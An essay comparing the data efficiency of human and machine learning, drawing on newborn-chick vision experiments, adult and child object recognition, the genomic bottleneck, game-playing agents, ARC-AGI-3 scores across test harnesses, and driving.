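Recordings from a child will always miss most of the child's experience. Justin Wood's group at Indiana University avoids this problem by raising newborn chicks, which can walk and see soon after hatching. In one experiment, chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in chambers whose only objects were images on two screens. For the first week, each chick saw one three-dimensional object turning through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous thing they see, so in the second week Wood tested whether they recognised the object by showing it from a new angle on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other. The chicks spent more time with the familiar object, and they recognised it from all 11 new ranges of viewing angles.

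This is hard because turning one of the objects could change the image more than swapping it for the other. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) simulated the same upbringing. They rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, moved a simulated chick around it and saved 80,000 images of what it would see. They then trained vision transformers on these images. These networks process an image as a sequence of small patches, with no built-in assumption that neighbouring patches belong together. Training made a network's representations of images more alike if the images came within 300 milliseconds of each other, and less alike otherwise.

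The networks matched or beat the chicks, and Pandey and colleagues concluded that they needed no more data than a newborn's visual system. Networks given fewer images did worse. Convolutional networks, which do have a built-in assumption about neighbouring parts of an image, did better still. Such an inherited bias therefore helps, but a network can do the task without it.

Pandey and colleagues matched the environment but not the number of images, though a rough count suggests the amounts were similar. If a chick sleeps half the time and its brain learns from a new image every tenth of a second while awake, it receives about 430,000 images in its first day and 3 million in its first week. The main networks went through their 80,000 images 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations.

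The networks got more help in the test than the chicks did. To get an answer from a network, the researchers trained a small classifier on labelled images of both objects. In the main test, these images covered 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, and the researchers tested the network on the twelfth. A chick gets no labels, and before the test it has never seen the other object or any other angle. The networks still matched the chicks when the labelled images came from only one range of angles, but those images included the unfamiliar object. Without any labels, the network scored significantly above chance, which is a weaker result than matching the chicks. The networks also had no control over movement or viewing direction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that seeing one object from many positions is enough for an ordinary network to learn to recognise it, but weaker evidence that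 the network needs no more help than a chick.

### Adults learning new objects

Adults have decades of visual experience before they see a new object, so a fair test should give the network prior training too. In *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) had adults learn to tell apart the objects in each of 64 pairs of unfamiliar computer-generated objects. On each trial, a picture appeared for a fifth of a second, the person pressed one of two keys, and the screen showed whether the answer was right. No picture appeared twice. People were guessing on the first trial, but they were right 65% of the time on the second, after one example, and 87% on the hundredth.

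The models learned in a much simpler way. Lee and DiCarlo took convolutional networks already trained on ImageNet and froze them, so that each layer turned a picture into a fixed list of numbers, x. The only part that learned was a set of weights, w, for each key. The model pressed the key with the largest weighted sum of x, and after the feedback the weights changed by a simple rule:

w ← w + βx

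Here β is a single number that depends on the feedback. Seven versions of the rule each calculated β in a different way. Combining them with 344 choices of network layer gave 2,408 models.

The choice of layer explained 99.8% of the variation in how closely the models resembled people, and the choice of learning rule explained less than 0.1%. The best models learned about as much as people over 100 trials and found roughly the same pairs difficult. This suggests that much of an adult's speed at learning new objects comes from already having a good representation of pictures, which even a crude rule can use. It doesn't show that learning rules are unimportant in general, because the seven rules are similar and the frozen networks had to be trained with a far more elaborate procedure.

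People still did better than all 2,408 models on the first five trials, although several models matched or beat them by the end. In a second experiment, people practised with one picture of each object and then had to recognise altered versions of it. They were nearly perfect when the object had moved, tilted or had a new background. The best models did worse than people when the picture was blurred or noisy, when parts of the object were missing, and when its size changed. Lee and DiCarlo's experiments can't show whether this is because people represent pictures better than the networks do or because they use a different method of learning from a single example.

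### Children and distorted pictures

Networks can match people at recognising blurred or noisy pictures, but usually only after training on enormous numbers of images. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested whether people also need a lot of experience. They showed 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults photographs for 0.3 seconds each, and asked which of 16 kinds of thing each photograph showed. Some photographs had up to 35% of their pixels turned black or white, and others were warped.

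Distortion reduced 4- to 6-year-olds' scores by about the same proportion as adults' scores. The young children scored lower overall mainly because they did badly on certain categories. They recognised 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but the two groups were nearly equal on aeroplanes. Even the youngest children coped better with heavy distortion than networks trained on ImageNet.

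Huber and colleagues then estimated how many images a person has seen from the time spent awake and the number of times the eyes pause each second. If every pause counts as a new image, a 14-year-old has seen about 780 million. SWAG, the network closest to that age group, trained on 3.6 billion images twice each, for a total of 7.2 billion, or about nine times as many. Many glances are redundant, so counting every pause makes this ratio too low. At one new image a second, the teenager's total falls to about 250 million and the ratio rises to about 30. At one every eight seconds, and with each of SWAG's images counted once, the ratio is a little over 100.

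The ratio is not large for every network. BiT-M trained on 14 million different images and was about as robust as a 6- or 7-year-old, who has seen about 13 million, counting one new image every eight seconds. But BiT-M was trained on each image many times, and Huber and colleagues found that the total number of presentations predicted robustness better than the number of different images.

People and networks can get similar scores while recognising things in different ways. When a picture had the shape of a cat and the texture of elephant skin, even the youngest children went by shape in 88% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The networks relied more on texture. People of different ages also tended to make mistakes on the same distorted pictures, while the networks' mistakes overlapped with people's only slightly more than expected by chance.

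### What separates a small gap from a large one

The gap is small or absent when a network learns to recognise one object from new angles, or to judge motion and depth. It is large when a network must recognise categories of things in unfamiliar pictures, or cope with distortions it has not met in training. One likely reason is that the same visual experience provides many samples for one task and few for another. Almost any two successive frames of a child's video provide a new example of how things move, and a week with one object provides thousands of views of it. But a home may contain only a few chairs, and a child may see kayaks only in a picture book.

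This would explain why Aw and colleagues' network learned nearly as much about motion and depth from 132 hours of one child's video as from 868 hours from many children. It would also explain why the word-learning model did so much better on Sam's frames, which show the same rooms and toys it trained on, than on new pictures. To check the explanation, researchers could train networks on equal hours of video from one home and from many homes. If it is right, the extra homes should help much more with categories than with motion.

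Children also see few different chairs, yet they learn the category. Huber and colleagues note that toddlers see few objects of any one kind but see each of them very often. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* proposes that this repetition lets infants generalise from so few objects. If so, a child's visual experience would be better training data than unrelated photographs, and the data would explain some of the gap between children and machines. But the networks trained on SAYCam and BabyView had this kind of data too, and still did worse than networks trained on photographs. If repeated views do explain how children generalise, they help only a learner that can use them, which suggests that the algorithm or something the child inherits also matters.

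The size of the remaining gap is uncertain because few studies have tested young children and models on the same visual problems. Huber and colleagues cite an estimate that self-supervised networks would need millions of years of natural visual experience to match human object recognition. Their own comparison, which used distorted pictures, gives a ratio between about 10 and 100, though the network had the advantage of training on photographs from the web. A better training method could shrink either figure, as Aw and colleagues' results show for motion and depth.

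## What evolution could have stored in the genome

The networks trained on children's recordings start from random parameters, whereas a newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If evolution did for the brain what pretraining does for a language model, then counting only the words a person encounters in one lifetime leaves out most of the training. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) describes an outer loop, in which evolution adjusts the genome over generations, and an inner loop, in which each animal learns during its life. Engineers train a network in a single process that has to do what both loops do, so Zador thinks "supervised evolution" would describe it about as well as "supervised learning", the usual name for training on labelled examples.

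Evolution had plenty of data, since Zador estimates that quadrillions of animals took part in it. But a baby inherits a genome rather than its ancestors' experiences, so only information that fits in the genome can give it a head start.

### How much the genome can hold

DNA is a string of chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds, so each base can carry 2 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, so it can hold about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives 3 gigabytes, the size of a text file that uses one byte per base.

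Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) conclude in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* that the genome likely holds far less than 6 billion bits of useful information. They measure this information by how much selection narrows the range of sequences that could have evolved. A position where selection fixes one particular base stores 2 bits, while a position that selection doesn't affect stores none, because chance decides its base. The brain also has no separate section of the genome. More than 90% of our genes are active in its development, according to the psychologist Gary Marcus in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), but the same genome has to build the rest of the body too.

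The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Specifying which of roughly 100 billion neurons a synapse connects to takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even without recording the strength of each connection. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Small animals don't have this problem. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate that a table of every possible connection among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* takes about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome could hold 200 million.

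Patel is therefore right that our genome can't contain anything like a trained network's parameters. But the size of a list of connections is a poor measure of knowledge. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that an adult's knowledge of a language takes up 1.5 megabytes, a five-hundredth of the genome's capacity. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022) cites an estimate that people add only 1 or 2 bits a second to permanent memory, or a couple of billion bits in a long life. By that estimate, the genome's upper limit is a few times larger than everything a person ever memorises, so lack of space can't rule out a lot of inherited knowledge. *Neuroscience and Literacy* (2020) argues partly from the size of the genome that children can't be born with detailed grammar. The argument from size fails if grammar is a small part of the 1.5 megabytes, although nobody has shown how genes would build a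 grammatical rule into a brain.

Evolution could have stored even less information specific to abilities that only humans have. Human and chimpanzee genomes are 99% similar, according to UCSF's *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains* (2025), so the differences come to about 7.5 megabytes, and many of them are probably due to chance. UCSF researchers studied the regions that have changed fastest, using neurons grown from human and chimpanzee cells. The human neurons grew multiple neurites, the thin extensions through which neurons connect. Such a change could make a brain larger or better at learning without giving it any new knowledge.

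### What a short code can build

Generating a structure can take far less information than describing it. A Julia set, an endlessly detailed fractal, would take unlimited data to record point by point, but a short formula produces it. Similarly, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size.

Real genomes use richer rules. Neurons carry chemical markers on their surfaces that can guide growing fibres to their targets. Much of the cortex seems to consist of copies of one basic circuit, which the genome needs to specify only once. Even the connection probabilities between cell types can encode an ability. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes how Stöckl, Lang and Maass evolved only those probabilities and obtained simulated networks that could control movement. The rules can also depend on age. In *Learning Time-Varying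 Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026), a small generator takes the animal's age as an input and wires up a controller for each stage of growth. Genes can specify drives too, such as hunger and curiosity.

One of Zador's own examples of a short rule is an instruction to search for the strongest possible Go player, given the rules of the game. The instruction fits in a sentence and contains no knowledge of good moves, so following it requires a procedure that can find them.

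### Animals that are competent at birth

Zador's main claim is that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, not from clever learning. His evidence is how early the behaviour appears. A colt walks within hours, a squirrel jumps between trees within months, and a spider is ready to hunt when it hatches. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the example of newly hatched turtles that head for the sea. No learning algorithm could extract those skills from so little experience. Fostering experiments also rule out teaching by parents. Some species of deer mouse dig longer and more complex burrows than others, and pups raised by mothers of another species still dig the kind their own species digs.

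Natural selection favours such a start. Suppose one species has 98% of adult performance at birth, while a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If they end up equally good, the first species outcompetes the second because more of its young survive the month. Learning is worthwhile when conditions change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit grows.

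Often the genome supplies a framework and experience fills it in. Rats have place cells, neurons that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. These cells form a map the first time a pup explores outside the nest, but the rat needs a new map for each new place. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces at first sight, but they have to learn to recognize individual faces.

This is strong evidence about colts and spiders, and it also fits the newborn chicks that recognised an object from new angles. It is weaker evidence about people, whom Zador calls an outlier because we spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. A baby can't walk for about a year, and the skills in the data gap, such as conversation and driving, come later still.

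### Squeezing a trained network through a small code

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested how much ability a small code can pass on. They used a small network as the genome. It takes the labels of two neurons in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair wires up the larger network. They trained the larger network briefly on a task, adjusted the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and used its output as the larger network's starting weights for the next cycle. For handwritten digits, they repeated this cycle 500 times. The table gives the larger network's accuracy before any further training, where guessing would score 10%.

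| Task | Compression | Accuracy as first wired | Accuracy after full training from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network trained to play the video game BeamRider played nearly as well after it was compressed about 3,500-fold. So a code hundreds or thousands of times smaller than a network can store most of its skill.

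The effect on learning was less impressive. On the photographs, the compressed networks had a head start, like Ben's with the birds, and then improved along the same curve as networks that started from random weights.

Results on new tasks were mixed. When the researchers moved the photograph network to pictures of house numbers, the compressed version learned as fast as a full copy of the weights, and both cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one. When they transferred only the first layer, the compressed version learned about 1.5 times faster than the copy. But a code trained on digits slightly slowed the learning of clothing categories, apparently because the network first had to unlearn the digits. A simulated cheetah adapted to stronger gravity faster with compression. Without it, the cheetah often learned tricks such as tumbling or sliding on its back, which worked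 badly under stronger gravity.

There are two main reasons to be cautious about applying this to brains. The procedure copies what a network learned back into its code, but animals can't write what they learn into their genes. The compression was also at most a few thousandfold, while the human brain would need about 600,000-fold.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) got further by copying modules, much as evolution duplicates genes. Its network reads a stream of ones and zeros and reports whether the number of ones among the last few digits is odd or even. Each time the network masters one length, it gains another copy of its basic module to handle a longer one. Linking 39 modules of 80 neurons, enough for 40 digits, takes about 243,000 weights if each weight is trained directly. A small generator that produces these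 weights needs orders of magnitude fewer parameters, and that number hardly grows as the task gets harder. The paper shows how few parameters can specify the wiring, but it didn't count training examples, so whether the wiring reduces the number needed remains unknown.

The most relevant experiment would evolve the learning rule and the wiring together, but Shuvaev and colleagues leave this for later work. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt had difficulty optimising the two jointly.

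### What babies know

The best-known candidate for inherited human knowledge is what the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge, a basic grasp of things like objects, sets and places. Psychologists infer it mostly from how long babies look at events. Infants a few months old tend to look longer at events that should be impossible, such as a ball that seems to have passed through a solid shelf. Spelke doubts that learning by association could produce abstractions like "object". In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus explains that even a little of this knowledge could save a lot of data, because a learner that already expects the world to contain lasting objects has fewer possibilities to rule out.

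Such knowledge needn't take much space. An opponent in a debate told Marcus that he accepted building convolution into a network because it takes only "three lines of code". Convolution applies the same small filter everywhere in an image. In a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, connecting every pair takes 100 million weights, while a single shared 5-by-5 filter takes 25.

Early appearance doesn't prove that core knowledge is inborn, however. A three-month-old has been awake for roughly 800 hours, and Aw and colleagues' network learned to judge motion and depth from 132 hours of one child's video. Some of what Spelke describes could therefore be learned quickly, given the right learning procedure. *The brain as a probabilistic transducer* (2021) proposes that the inborn part of the brain mainly determines what a baby attends to and learns first, which shapes everything it learns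 later. On that view, evolution ensures that the baby gets the experiences it needs to form the concept of an object, rather than supplying the concept itself.

### Skills too recent to inherit

Sutskever's reply to the evolutionary objection relies on skills that people acquired too recently for evolution to have prepared them. The biology supports this premise. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates Worden's 1995 result that the genetic information affecting a part of an organism can't grow faster than a rate set by the strength of selection on that part. People have been writing for about 5,000 years, or 200 generations, and until recently few of them could read. They have been programming computers for about three generations, and there is no sign that programmers leave more descendants. The genome can therefore contain almost nothing that evolved for either skill.

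But people may reuse abilities that evolved for something else, such as the sense of number on Chollet's list. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever told Patel that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his time at home and seen little variety. He allowed that evolution might explain this. A teenager learning to drive adds steering and traffic rules to evolved abilities to see and move.

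Reading also builds on existing abilities. A child starting school already speaks the language and can tell small shapes apart, so learning to read is largely learning to connect shapes to speech. *Neuroscience and Literacy* attributes reading to a "language ready brain" with a general capacity for symbols, which can learn speech, writing or sign in the right social setting. Programming draws on planning, following instructions and, by the time most people try it, years of reading and arithmetic.

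People also shaped these skills to suit themselves. Alphabets, number notation, programming languages and car controls all went through many versions, and the versions that people found hard to learn tended to disappear. We would therefore expect these skills to fit the brain well even if the brain hadn't changed at all. People don't learn all of these skills quickly, either. Children take several years of daily lessons to learn arithmetic, and many adults never become comfortable with algebra.

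A weaker version of Sutskever's argument still holds. Reuse explains why a new skill is easy to start, but it explains less well how people go on to do things unlike anything in their ancestors' lives, such as proving theorems about infinite sets. Whatever lets them do so must be general, so it looks more like a way of learning than a store of facts. Sutskever drew the same conclusion, saying that mathematics and coding point to "some fundamental thing" and probably not to a complicated prior.

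### Knowledge or a way of learning

The evolutionary objection covers two different claims. The first is that evolution gave the brain knowledge, so people start with an advantage that the networks lack. If so, the third premise of the argument from the data gap is false. The second is that evolution gave the brain a good way of learning. This agrees with the argument's conclusion and only explains where the better algorithm came from. *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) points out that the brain's learning rules and loss functions also arose through evolution.

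Patel takes the second view. He compares evolution's contribution to finding the right loss functions and hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. In this comparison, the training itself still happens during a person's life. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) similarly describes the genome as specifying a process that builds a brain able to learn. Zador is closer to this view than his attack on clever learning algorithms suggests. He thinks the bottleneck may favour general rules for wiring and for changing synapses, because these take up little space and work in many situations. He also notes that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours, so the small size of the human genome may be an advantage rather than an unavoidable limit.

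Inherited knowledge should help a learner only at the start, as it did for the compressed networks, while a better inherited learning procedure should reduce the data needed at every stage. Frank found that children need fewer and fewer hearings to learn each new word, which doesn't look like the effect of a fixed head start from birth. The genome could still explain this if genes schedule the growth of memory and attention so that a child learns better at two than at one.

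## What earlier experience contributes to learning games, driving and new tasks

An adult learning a new video game already has some inherited knowledge and decades of experience seeing, moving and using machines, while a network that starts from random parameters has neither. Many of the best-known comparisons between people and machines use such a network, so they don't separate the effect of what the adult already knows from the effect of how the adult learns.

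### Atari and StarCraft

In 2015 DeepMind published the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, which learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. It trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 38 days of nonstop play at 60 frames a second. DeepMind compared it with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours, so DQN had roughly 460 times as much practice.

DQN is model-free, meaning that it estimates how much reward each move will bring without learning to predict what the game will do next. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) contrasts this with planning, in which a player uses a model of the game to work out moves in advance. The paper conjectures that a competent player of the Atari game Frostbite could switch to a new goal with little or no further practice.

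DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, or about 18 years of play if each game lasted ten minutes. It then played against versions of itself for thousands of years of game time and ended up in the top 0.2% of ranked players. Someone who plays ten hours a day for five years gets about two years of play, so AlphaStar had at least a thousand times as much practice as a dedicated professional, even though it began by copying people.

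These ratios don't show how much of the difference comes from what the human players already knew. One way to find out is to test people on tasks where that knowledge doesn't help.

### Hiding what players already know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids spikes and enemies to fetch a key and open a door. They told players only to finish quickly using the arrow keys. They then redrew the game in several ways, each hiding something that players could normally guess from the picture, but kept the rules, layout and shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

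| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Textures hide which surfaces hold the player up | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| The same, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
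| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All this information hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

In the last version people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game.

Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning agent with random starting parameters, using a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding the meaning of objects, their locations or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent. It took nearly twice as long only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network is built to treat similar patches of an image as similar things. This is good evidence that people slowed down because they could no longer use what they knew, rather than because the pictures were more complicated.

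The results also allow a rough estimate of how much that knowledge helps. People finished an ordinary version of the smaller game with about 3,000 key presses, and the agent took about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. If hiding everything slowed people down 11-fold on the smaller game, as it did on the larger one, they would need about 33,000 key presses, and the agent would still need over 100 times as many. On this estimate, visual knowledge explains about one of the three orders of magnitude between people and the agent.

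The true share could be larger. Players in the hardest version still knew that things fall, that the left arrow usually moves a character left, and that games have goals. The 20-minute average is also probably too low, because many people gave up and nobody could play for more than 30 minutes. On the other hand, decoys may mislead people as well as deprive them of knowledge. Misleading pictures slowed players more than blank blocks did, so a wrong expectation can be worse than none.

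Dubey and colleagues showed this disadvantage of earlier experience with another small game, in which a robot could walk to a princess or explore empty-looking space that contained hidden rewards. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

They also noticed that the knowledge that mattered most in the game is what children acquire earliest. Babies seem to expect separate, solid objects by two months and to group similar things by three to five months, but they recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. So a large part of an adult's advantage at a new game may date from the first months of life. These experiments can't show whether babies inherit that knowledge or learn it quickly.

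### Giving a machine the same knowledge

The opposite experiment is to build a person's expectations into a machine. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, did this with an agent called EMPA. It assumes that a game consists of kinds of objects, that something may happen when two kinds touch, and that there are conditions for winning and losing. Its task is to find the rulebook, θ, that best explains what it has seen, using Bayes' rule:

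p(θ | what happened) ∝ p(what happened | θ) × p(θ)

The first term on the right is how well the rulebook predicted events, and the second is how plausible the rulebook was before those events. EMPA explores by bringing together kinds of objects that it has never seen touch. It then uses its best rulebook as a simulator to search for a winning sequence of moves, and rewards itself for reaching intermediate goals such as picking up a key.

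Even with ten kinds of objects, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible rulebooks. Identifying the right one takes only about 125 bits of information if they are all equally likely. People usually learn these games in several hundred actions, so an average of half a bit per action would be enough.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. They scored each player by multiplying the fraction of levels won by the number of levels won per step. EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games, and it outscored them on about two thirds of all 90. DDQN, an improved version of DQN, scored more than 100 times worse than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times worse on 22. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, people and EMPA won all five levels within 1,000 steps. DDQN needed 250,000 steps to win the first two and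 never won the other three.

These ratios overstate the difference in data because the score drops with failure as well as slowness. A player who wins one level out of five scores a twenty-fifth as much as one who wins all five in the same number of steps. DDQN was also designed to reach high scores eventually, and it still moves at random during the first thousand steps, when most people have already finished. Newer agents such as EfficientZero and Dreamer, which learn partly from play they simulate themselves, need much less experience than DDQN.

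EMPA had two kinds of help that people don't get. Its input was a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to learn to see. It also considered only sets of rules written in a language that designers use for games of this type, so something close to the correct rules was always among them.

Even so, the result makes a special human learning rule look less necessary for this sort of task, because ordinary Bayesian inference and search learned as fast as people when given the right knowledge. Knowledge of objects wasn't enough, though, since EMPA failed badly on many games when Tsividis and colleagues replaced its purposeful exploration with random moves. Knowing which experiment to try next could count as either a prior or part of a learning algorithm, an ambiguity that Chollet admitted in his definition of intelligence.

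### Comparing adults with trained models

A fairer comparison would match pretraining with evolution and childhood together, and learning a new task from the prompt with what an adult learns in an afternoon. Frontier models often learn well from the prompt. They can pick up an invented notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the instructions once.

If pretraining corresponds to evolution and childhood, the data gap remains, but it lies in reaching an adult's starting point. Models use trillions of words to get there, while a person gets there with a genome of at most 750 megabytes and a childhood's experience. The argument about the brain's algorithm would then have to rest on how children acquire their priors rather than on how quickly adults learn to drive or play a game.

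The match is also imperfect at the second stage, because a model loses what it learned from a prompt once the prompt is gone, unless a developer trains it in, while an adult may remember the game a year later. Adults also differ a lot in how well they learn new abstract tasks. The psychologists Andrew Nam and James McClelland gave adults a short tutorial in a reasoning task based on Sudoku, with explanations whenever they answered wrongly. Those who mastered the task did so within a few puzzles and could solve puzzles unlike the ones they had practised on. But fewer than half of the participants found a valid strategy, and those who had taken algebra and geometry at school were more likely to succeed.

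School mathematics may have taught people to look for general rules, or people who are good at such tasks may take more mathematics. The study can't settle which. Either way, some educated adults learn an abstract rule quickly after being given an explanation, but that doesn't make such learning a basic property of human brains or a standard that every machine should meet.

### Unfamiliar games with no instructions

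A test released in March 2026 comes close to the like-for-like comparison. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes 135 small games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players have at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell, and are not told the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and recognisable pictures so that players would need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and agents with goals. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier.

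The score depends on the number of actions, counted from the player's first contact with the game. For each level,

level score = (actions a person needed ÷ actions the AI needed)²

An AI that uses twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1%. An AI that uses fewer actions than the person gets a small, capped bonus. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action. The foundation stops a run once it has used five times the human number of actions, when finishing the level would score only 4%.

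The human figures come from 458 members of the public who played at a test centre in San Francisco. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline in the formula is now the median player among those who finished the level. It used to be the second-best player, but one lucky early choice could distort that baseline.

The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one. Most attempts fail, even in the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. The median excludes anyone who got stuck on a level, so a score of 100% represents a successful player and is well above what a typical person would score.

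Scores for AI systems rose very quickly in 2026.

| Month | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | General prompt, no special tools |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | ARC Prize's test |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | OpenAI's own test, with two extra settings |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |

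The Decoder reported the July scores. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself and loses the rest of its reasoning before the next move. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the reasoning and compresses long conversations when necessary. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement to these two features.

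The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats 62.7% as the result that the benchmark supports. That is the right figure for comparing companies' models, since the Standard harness is the same for all of them. For comparing a model with a person, I think the Provider Adapter score is closer to fair, because people remember what they did a minute ago without writing it down. Astra's Standard scores also varied from 17.5% to 62.7% with the amount of reasoning it was allowed, whereas its Provider Adapter scores never fell below 96.7%. Much of its difficulty in the Standard harness therefore probably came from poor memory for what it had already found out.

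ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, run with the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra also kept notes in its own compact code, recording objects, positions, rules and planned moves. EMPA's designers had to supply that sort of representation, but Astra produced it after general training.

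There are good reasons to doubt that this proves the model learns better than people. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that researchers warned Astra's scores depend on heavily optimised testing conditions. The games are also short and deterministic, with fixed rules and a definite end. ARC Prize itself declined to call the result general intelligence.

Practice on similar games is a more serious problem for the comparison. The foundation believes that developers' models had trained, whether deliberately or not, on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its two earlier tests. When it tested Gemini 3 on one of them, the model used the puzzles' number code for colours, although the prompt never mentioned the code. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 made its private games different from the public ones so that such practice would not help, but outsiders can't tell how many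 similar games Astra had practised on. A person who grew up with video games has the same kind of advantage, though surely on a much smaller scale.

Still, a trained model now learns at least some unfamiliar tasks in fewer actions than a successful adult uses. For those tasks, the first premise of the argument is false when both learners can use their earlier experience. The test counts only actions, so the model may do far more processing per action than a person does.

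### Adding a skill to a trained model

Patel replies that even a pretrained model needs far more teaching for its next skill than an educated adult, who doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. His Dwarkesh Podcast essay cites job advertisements from the companies that supply training data. These companies, which earn billions of dollars a year, seek specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to draft securities filings, and consultants to write market research.

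Learning by trial and reward still requires examples, because a model that never produces a correct answer is never rewarded. Experts have to demonstrate the skill until the model has some chance of getting it right. The same essay describes a similar problem in robotics. A person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for AI systems to do complex, open-ended physical work.

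The size of this second gap is unclear. Patel describes hundreds of experts for each skill and suggests that a model practises on millions of tasks, but he doesn't estimate how few would be enough to match a trainee. A trainee lawyer spends years at university before drafting a securities filing, and then has a senior lawyer correct the drafts. Companies also want a model that handles every client's variant of the task without supervision, a stricter target than a first competent attempt. The hundreds of experts may be there to supply that variety. But it is hard to see why a model that learns a new game in a few dozen moves would need so many people to teach it to format documents, unless its fast learning covers a narrower range of tasks than an adult's.

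The foundation behind ARC-AGI-3 reached a similar view in March. It wrote that models reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and get exact feedback, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field. Many of Nam and McClelland's participants failed a simple reasoning task, which suggests that this overstates human flexibility. Astra's later success shows that models were less limited than they seemed.

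### Driving

Driving is the best-known example of a skill that people learn quickly. A teenager who practices for twenty hours at 30 miles an hour drives 600 miles, while a company that trains its cars on 200 million miles uses about 330,000 times as much. But the teenager has also spent sixteen years looking at the world and moving through it, or about 85,000 waking hours. The company's miles amount to 6.7 million hours at the same speed, so counting those waking hours reduces the ratio to about 80.

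Patel estimates a gap of a thousand to ten thousand times even with the teenager's childhood included, which would require at least 2.5 billion miles of training data. Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles, but the company doesn't publish how many of them it trains on. Childhood also contributes less to driving than its length suggests, because a child spends most of it indoors and hardly any of it steering, so the real gap is larger than 80 times.

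Newly licensed teenagers also crash much more often than experienced drivers, while companies want self-driving cars that are safer than both. In the United States, someone dies in a crash about once every 80 million miles, so a company needs hundreds of millions of miles to show that its cars are as safe as human drivers. It would need those miles even if the cars had learned to drive perfectly on the first day.

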